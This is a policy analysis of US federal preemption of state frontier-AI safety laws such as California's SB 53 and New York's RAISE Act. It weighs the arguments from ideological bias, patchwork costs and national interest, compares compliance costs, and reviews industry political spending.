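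SB 53's incident rule is less protective than the federal one. California gives developers 15 days to report an incident, while the federal bill gives them 72 hours, and California's rule mostly covers incidents that have already harmed someone. The state rule would therefore probably be preempted, but the public would lose little, because developers would have to report sooner and about more events. California could still receive the reports if its attorney general opted in. SB 53 also already allows the state to avoid the dispute by designating the federal standard as a substitute for its own.

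*The RAISE Act's framework rule* is more protective than the federal bill for some companies. New York requires the software company that earned $600 million last year and has spent $800 million on AI over three years to publish and follow a safety framework. The federal bill does not, because the company has spent less than $1 billion. New York's rule would survive for that company on almost any reading of "more protective".

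The comparison is closer for OpenAI. Federal law would also require a framework, subject to minimum standards and a licensed verifier, so New York's rule might add only the requirement of a description "in detail". That requirement might be enough for the rule to survive preemption if judges compared single duties, but if they compared whole laws, the federal regime would look stronger and New York's might be preempted.

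The July clause would have barred New York's publication requirement for both companies, unless the word "new" exempted existing laws. Under a federal floor, states would probably lose, at worst, only rules that the federal government has matched or improved on.

### The position in December 2026

H.R. 9925 has not passed either chamber. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). LegiScan recorded no action on the FRONTIER Act after its referral to two House committees on the day of its introduction. Trahan's update does not appear to have been published in full by early December. Unfinished bills lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce the bill.

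They will introduce it in a Congress controlled by Democrats, who won both chambers in November and take over in January. In July Trahan needed a Republican partner to get a bill considered at all, and accepting preemption was part of getting one. Her party will now decide which bills get a vote, so she has much less reason to accept a ceiling. This may explain why she proposed a floor after the election, though criticism from groups such as ARI could explain it too. Her announcement described the updated bill as hers, and it is not clear whether Obernolte supports the change.

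The election makes a moratorium like the one proposed in 2025, with no federal standard behind it, very unlikely to pass the next Congress, but it does not guarantee a federal floor. Most bills will still need 60 votes in the Senate, and President Trump could issue a veto that only two-thirds of each chamber could override. Transformer said the election had made strong AI legislation much more likely, with Trump's signature the remaining obstacle. He has asked for a single national framework with light burdens, whereas Trahan's update includes audits and daily fines and would let states go further.

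Congress is finishing the annual defence bill, which Republican leaders tried to use for preemption in 2025. The bill gives them one more chance to preempt state AI laws while they control both chambers. In early December, members were considering tighter controls on AI chip exports for the bill. No preemption text seems to have become public, although the bill could still change before the final votes.

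## Whether the reasons for preemption apply to frontier-model laws

Supporters of any preemption bill in the next Congress will probably argue, as they have since 2025, that states force ideological bias into AI models, that a patchwork of state laws costs too much, and that AI development is a national matter. They developed these arguments largely with other laws in mind, and some apply to SB 53 and the RAISE Act much better than others.

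### Ideological bias

*Patchwork or Consensus?* (Hayden, 2026), a memo for the conservative Institute for Family Studies, says the Trump administration has defended preemption by citing "woke" laws such as Colorado's AI Act and New York's RAISE Act. That label is hard to justify for the RAISE Act or for SB 53, the law it closely follows.

None of the SB 53 duties that the law firm Mayer Brown (2025) lists concerns what a model says about politics or how it treats people of different races. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier rules by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), found that the American bills cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and serious crimes committed with little human control. Most also cover loss of control. The European Union's rules also cover large-scale manipulation and violations of rights, which the American bills leave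 out. These are the subjects most likely to start an argument about ideology.

The administration has not explained the connection either. Alexei Klestoff, a lawyer at ZwillGen, said the leaked draft of the December 2025 order accused state laws of requiring false results "with little, if any, explanation of how the laws do that" (quoted by Duball, in *Renewed push to preempt US state AI laws gains steam*).

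A critic could still find an indirect link to political persuasion through the frameworks. A large developer must follow its own framework, even on subjects that SB 53 doesn't list as catastrophic risks. If a developer promised in its framework to assess models for harmful manipulation, California could perhaps penalise it for skipping the assessment, and judging manipulation may involve judging political persuasion. But the developer would have chosen to include the subject, and the state doesn't control how the model answers. The objection would be stronger if a state copied the European list of risks.

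Even the laws that prompted the charge are becoming rarer. No state passed a bill like Colorado's in 2025, and Virginia's governor vetoed the one that came closest. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Babwah Brennen, 2026) describes a "near total collapse" of broad protection against algorithmic discrimination.

### What the bill counts include

The usual evidence for a patchwork is the number of state bills. Hayden reports that David Sacks, the White House adviser, cited 1,200 AI bills introduced in 2026 and described "fifty different directions".

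MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy* counts 1,208 AI bills introduced and 144 enacted in 2025, up from 634 and 99 the year before. The firm defines an AI bill broadly, including budget items, study groups, and laws on self-driving cars and facial recognition (MultiState, *2025 Enacted AI Laws*, 2025). It also counts matching bills introduced in the two chambers of New York's legislature separately.

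Of the 144 laws enacted in 2025, 67 deal with deepfakes. Another 27 impose no duties on anyone, and 22 apply only to public bodies. The remaining 28 impose duties on private developers or deployers, often in a single field such as health insurance. SB 53 and the RAISE Act are two of those 28.

Other trackers count AI laws differently. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, counted 131 laws enacted in 2025, using data from the National Conference of State Legislatures. The data are from July 2025, before either governor had signed a frontier-model law, so the count includes neither law. Winters and Weiland (2025), in *Debunking The Deregulators*, found 219 laws in a Vanderbilt University database, 62% of them in states that Trump won in 2024. They also cite a tracker limited to general rules for private organisations, which listed 56 bills and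 six laws.

The burden could still be heavy despite these numbers, because one broad law can cost more than a hundred narrow ones. Bills that fail can also return or spread to other states, which R Street's *AI Policy Contagion* compares to an infection. But a count of bills mentioning AI is poor evidence about frontier-model laws, because only a tiny share of those bills regulate frontier models.

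By March 2026, legislators in 44 states had introduced over 800 AI bills, according to the Free State Foundation (2026), a free-market think tank. But growth in state AI laws has also slowed. Babwah Brennen reports that 29 states had enacted 109 AI laws by 1 July, compared with 121 laws in 39 states at the same point in 2025. He thinks federal pressure may have reduced the number of states passing them, although he found no clear pattern by party or by the amount of broadband money at stake.

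### How CCIA reached $600 billion

The largest figure in the patchwork argument comes from CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025), which estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion from 2026 through 2035. CCIA published the paper while Republican leaders were trying to add preemption to the defence bill.

The smaller part, $39 billion, comes from cheaper contracting. The government will spend about $1.3 trillion on consultants, accountants and other professional services over the decade. CCIA's own research found that workers who use AI tools are 15% more productive, and CCIA assumes that national rules would raise adoption by 20%. Multiplying 15% by 20% gives a 3% productivity gain, and 3% of $1.3 trillion is $39 billion.

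The other $561 billion is tax revenue. CCIA uses the Penn Wharton Budget Model's estimate that AI will raise US economic output by 1.5% by 2035, or about $660 billion that year. The federal government usually collects 17.3% of output in taxes, so it would collect another $114 billion in 2035. Smaller amounts in the earlier years make up the rest.

Penn Wharton estimated the effect of AI, but CCIA credits all of it to preemption. The calculation works only if AI would add nothing to economic output while state laws stayed in force. Yet CCIA says workers already gain 15% from AI without federal preemption, and elsewhere in the same article it claims only that state laws would delay "most" of the benefits.

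If preemption instead increased the economic gain by 20%, the figure CCIA uses for adoption in its contracting estimate, the extra tax revenue would be about $112 billion, and the total would fall from $600 billion to $151 billion. That lower total still depends on the 20%, for which CCIA offers no evidence. In another version of the estimate, CCIA's chief economist, Wagener, arrived at up to $269 billion, with $65 billion from contracting and $204 billion from taxes.

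CCIA assigns no part of the savings to frontier-model laws, and the costs it describes mostly don't come from them. Its example is a contractor that has to certify one model for California and another for New York, but neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires anyone to certify a model. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) points out that the New York act exempts companies that only use, host or build on other companies' models, as most consultants and accountants do. A frontier-model law could still affect these companies if it delayed a model's release or led a developer to raise prices, but CCIA doesn't estimate either effect.

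The US Chamber of Commerce, the largest business lobby, also draws on evidence about a different kind of law. Its analyst Crenshaw describes a study that projects the effects of Colorado's 2024 act onto the whole country. The study uses the Common Sense Institute's estimate that Colorado would lose 40,000 jobs and $7 billion in output by 2030 because of the act. Colorado has since repealed the act, and its duties had little in common with SB 53's.

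### What compliance might cost

Neither California nor New York appears to have published an official estimate of what its frontier-model law costs developers. The California Legislature's fiscal analysis of SB 53 covers costs to the state, such as enforcing the whistleblower rules, and lists some of them as "unknown". The best evidence on developers' costs comes from similar rules and one critic's experiment.

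*How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) reviewed California's official assessment of new privacy rules on automated decisions about housing, jobs and lending. Colorado's act contained similar provisions, so the assessment is a reasonable guide to the cost of a broad harm-based law. The assessment estimated that each business would need 240 to 360 hours of programmers' time in the first year. Its estimate of the total cost, $835 million, is an average of scenarios in which the rules covered a quarter, half or all of 52,326 businesses.

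Far fewer companies train frontier models. When the Biden administration proposed reporting duties for the most advanced models and computing clusters, the Commerce Department expected the duties to cover zero to 15 companies. Brookings says SB 53 applies to "only a handful of actors". *SB 53 FAQs*, an explainer written for an earlier draft of the bill, names only OpenAI and xAI as developers publicly known to meet its thresholds, though more have probably met them since.

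In *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (2025), Rinehart asked several language models to estimate how many hours a company would need to comply with New York's RAISE bill as it stood in June 2025. The answers ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours in later years. These estimates are weak evidence, but they probably overstate the work the final act requires, because Rinehart opposed the bill and tested a stricter version.

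The comparison below uses his highest estimate, the top of the Commerce Department's range, and the hourly rate for lawyers in California's assessment, so it probably overstates the paperwork cost of a frontier-model law.

| First-year cost | California's automated-decision rules | A frontier-model law |
|---|---|---|
| Businesses covered | About 30,500, the average of the scenarios | 15 |
| Hours per business | 240 to 360 | 2,810 |
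| Hourly rate | $91.14 | $100.61 |
| Cost per business | $21,874 to $32,810 | About $283,000 |
| Total | $835 million | About $4.2 million |

Each frontier developer would pay roughly ten times as much as an ordinary business would under California's automated-decision rules, but the total cost across all developers would be almost 200 times smaller. The cost per developer, $283,000, is less than 0.06% of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue. Even if all 50 states passed frontier-model laws and developers had to repeat all their compliance work in each state, the total would be about $212 million, a quarter of the cost of California's automated-decision rules alone.

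The figures could be too low. Industry groups, including CCIA, said the Commerce Department had greatly underestimated the work its proposed reports would take. The comparison also leaves out fees for Illinois's outside audits and, more importantly, the cost of delaying a release. If a state rule held up a model that would earn $10 million a day, a week's delay would cost $70 million, far more than the paperwork. SB 53 sets no waiting period, but a ban on releasing dangerous models could delay a release.

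Companies would also do much of the work without the state laws. By December 2025, twelve companies had published policies on severe risks from their models, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The first appeared in 2023, two years before SB 53.

That history also gives opponents a better argument, that the laws achieve little. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that five leading developers had published or updated fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached, but that these had "weak teeth" and sometimes lacked numerical thresholds or truly independent audits. Rinehart also doubts the laws' premise, arguing that the danger from biological or chemical weapons lies in access to the materials rather than in AI models. Both objections apply to federal frontier rules as much as to state ones, so they don't help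 someone who wants Congress to enact the same duties nationally.

### Similar laws now, different laws later

California's and New York's frontier-model laws are now very similar. Bloomberg Government's *New York’s RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come* calls the differences modest. *SB 53 FAQs* argued that a developer already complying with the frontier bills then pending in New York and Michigan would face little extra cost in California, because most of the duties overlapped.

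In *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, however, the law firm Wiley called the act "another unique state standard", largely because of its 72-hour reporting deadline. A company can handle differing deadlines by meeting the shortest one everywhere. Illinois's audit requirement is a larger departure from other states' laws, and CSIS notes that a pending Michigan bill also contains one.

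New York Governor Hochul said in September 2026 that the state could also require safeguards such as a "kill switch" to shut a model down (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). A few months earlier, CSIS had concluded that the kill-switch idea, which was in California's vetoed SB 1047, had lost support.

A kill-switch requirement would make the patchwork objection much stronger, because a developer can write one framework to satisfy several states but has to build a shutdown mechanism into the product. A developer that publishes a model's weights can't shut down the copies other people have downloaded. Unless New York exempted those copies, its rule could stop a company from publishing weights anywhere in the country, even if every other state wanted them published.

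More companies could also come under the existing laws. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) predicts that more models will cross the computing threshold as hardware improves. The revenue test would still exempt most young companies from the heavier duties.

Frontier-model laws have spread slowly so far. A handful of states introduced frontier bills in 2026, and only Illinois enacted a full one. Connecticut adopted just the whistleblower protection. States can also reduce duplication themselves. In September, *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposed that states exchange confidential reports through a platform that financial regulators already use.

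Preempting these laws now would therefore save little, and the case for it depends mostly on what states may do next. Possible future state laws are a legitimate reason for Congress to act, because a law is easier to replace before companies and regulators have built systems around it. But they justify limiting conflicting design rules more than removing duties that three states already share.

### A national matter

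The argument that AI is a national matter fits frontier-model laws better than rules against discrimination. When a Denver landlord rejects a tenant, most of the harm stays in Colorado, and states have long had their own civil-rights laws. A model that helped someone release a virus could kill people in every state, including states that had chosen not to regulate it.

States also have poor incentives to get such rules right. A state without AI companies could impose strict duties while other states bear most of the economic cost. A state that depends on the industry might regulate too little, since most of the people it would protect live elsewhere.

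The federal government has expertise and powers that states lack, including classified knowledge of weapons that it can use to test models, and control over exports. CSIS reports that after Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026, the White House considered requiring a government review of the most capable models before their release. It settled for a voluntary arrangement in June. That month it issued an export-control directive blocking foreign citizens' access to two Anthropic models. The Commerce Department's AI testing centre, CAISI, now has agreements to evaluate models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release.

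These steps strengthen the argument for federal control but weaken the leaked draft's claim that catastrophic risk is purely speculative, because an administration that restricts models on security grounds evidently thinks some of them are dangerous.

A single federal law could give everyone the same protection, let developers report once, and send the reports to officials who can act on them. Hayden rejects the administration's claim that state laws form a dire patchwork, but still accepts a narrowly written preemption clause as a normal part of American law.

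One argument for letting states act first is that there is no federal statute. CSIS adds that states serve as "test beds". Their strictest proposals failed and the more moderate ones became law, which gives Congress some idea of what legislators and companies will accept. Obernolte and Trahan used the states' work this way when they copied passages from SB 53 into their June draft.

The comparison to an experiment has limits, however. If California requires a framework and Texas doesn't, people in both states still use the same models, so comparing the states can't show whether frameworks prevent disasters. State laws can show whether a 72-hour deadline is workable or whether auditors find anything, which would be useful to Congress if it writes its own rules. Illinois's audits, due to start in 2028, could supply evidence that no other state law will.

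### Where the companies stand

AI companies disagree about frontier-model laws more than the campaign for preemption suggests. According to the United States Studies Centre in Sydney, Anthropic was an early supporter of SB 53, although it said it would prefer a consistent federal approach. OpenAI and Meta gave the law soft support but warned that different state rules could slow innovation. Industry lobby groups opposed it.

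Opponents had already won several changes to the bill. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection says legislators dropped the audits "to address opposition concerns". They also raised the revenue threshold for the fuller duties from $100 million to $500 million and removed the attorney general's power to adjust the definitions by regulation. These concessions reduced the number of companies affected and made the law harder to tighten later, but they were unrelated to the number of states passing such laws.

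Andreessen Horowitz has opposed state frontier laws more openly, and it used the RAISE Act as an example in its constitutional argument against state AI laws. In August 2025 the firm, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and other investors launched Leading the Future, a super PAC (a group that can spend unlimited sums on elections), with more than $100 million. Brockman donates personally, so his donations don't establish OpenAI's position, but they make its soft support for SB 53 look weaker.

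Leading the Future says it supports AI regulation but wants Congress to take the lead. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, thinks Leading the Future's founders were responding to Anthropic's support for state legislation. Without that support, he said, "I don't think any of this would have happened necessarily" (quoted in Rogelberg, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*). If he is right, frontier bills were a central reason for the industry's political campaign.

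### The campaign against Alex Bores

The group's most prominent target was Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him even though, according to an Associated Press report carried by Newsday (2026), it had opposed his original bill but accepted the milder version that became law.

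Groups favouring AI safety rules, including Public First Action, which Anthropic backs, spent $19 million supporting Bores. He lost the Democratic primary on 23 June 2026 to Micah Lasher, another assemblyman, who won 39% of the vote.

The result was at most a small victory for opponents of frontier-model laws. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, and Rogelberg reports that he promised to pursue the same AI agenda as Bores. He was also the favourite and had $10 million in support from former mayor Michael Bloomberg. Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future targeted him, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026), so the attacks may have helped make him a serious candidate.

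Kovacevich thinks both sides were partly trying to influence other politicians. A state legislator considering a frontier bill now knows that its sponsor might face millions of dollars in hostile advertising, but that wealthy supporters might spend even more in response. By late June, AI-related groups had spent more than $50 million on the 2026 elections, with nearly $28 million from the side favouring safety rules and $22 million from its opponents.

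### Accident or opposition

The 2025 moratorium may have covered frontier-model laws only incidentally. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act was in force, the moratorium's sponsors seldom mentioned catastrophic risk, and its text covered almost every state AI law. Later actions targeted frontier-model laws specifically. The leaked draft order attacked SB 53's premise, White House officials rejected Utah's frontier bill without discussing amendments, and Leading the Future chose the RAISE Act's sponsor as its top target. Section 9 of the July FRONTIER Act was also aimed at these laws, but it was part of a plan to replace them with federal duties.

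Opponents of the state laws have different objections. OpenAI and Meta have mainly objected to separate state rules, and a federal law with similar duties would largely resolve that objection. Leading the Future accepted a disclosure law after New York removed the ban on risky releases, so the strictness of the original bill probably mattered to it as well. An official who considers catastrophic risk speculative would object to the same duties even in a single federal law.
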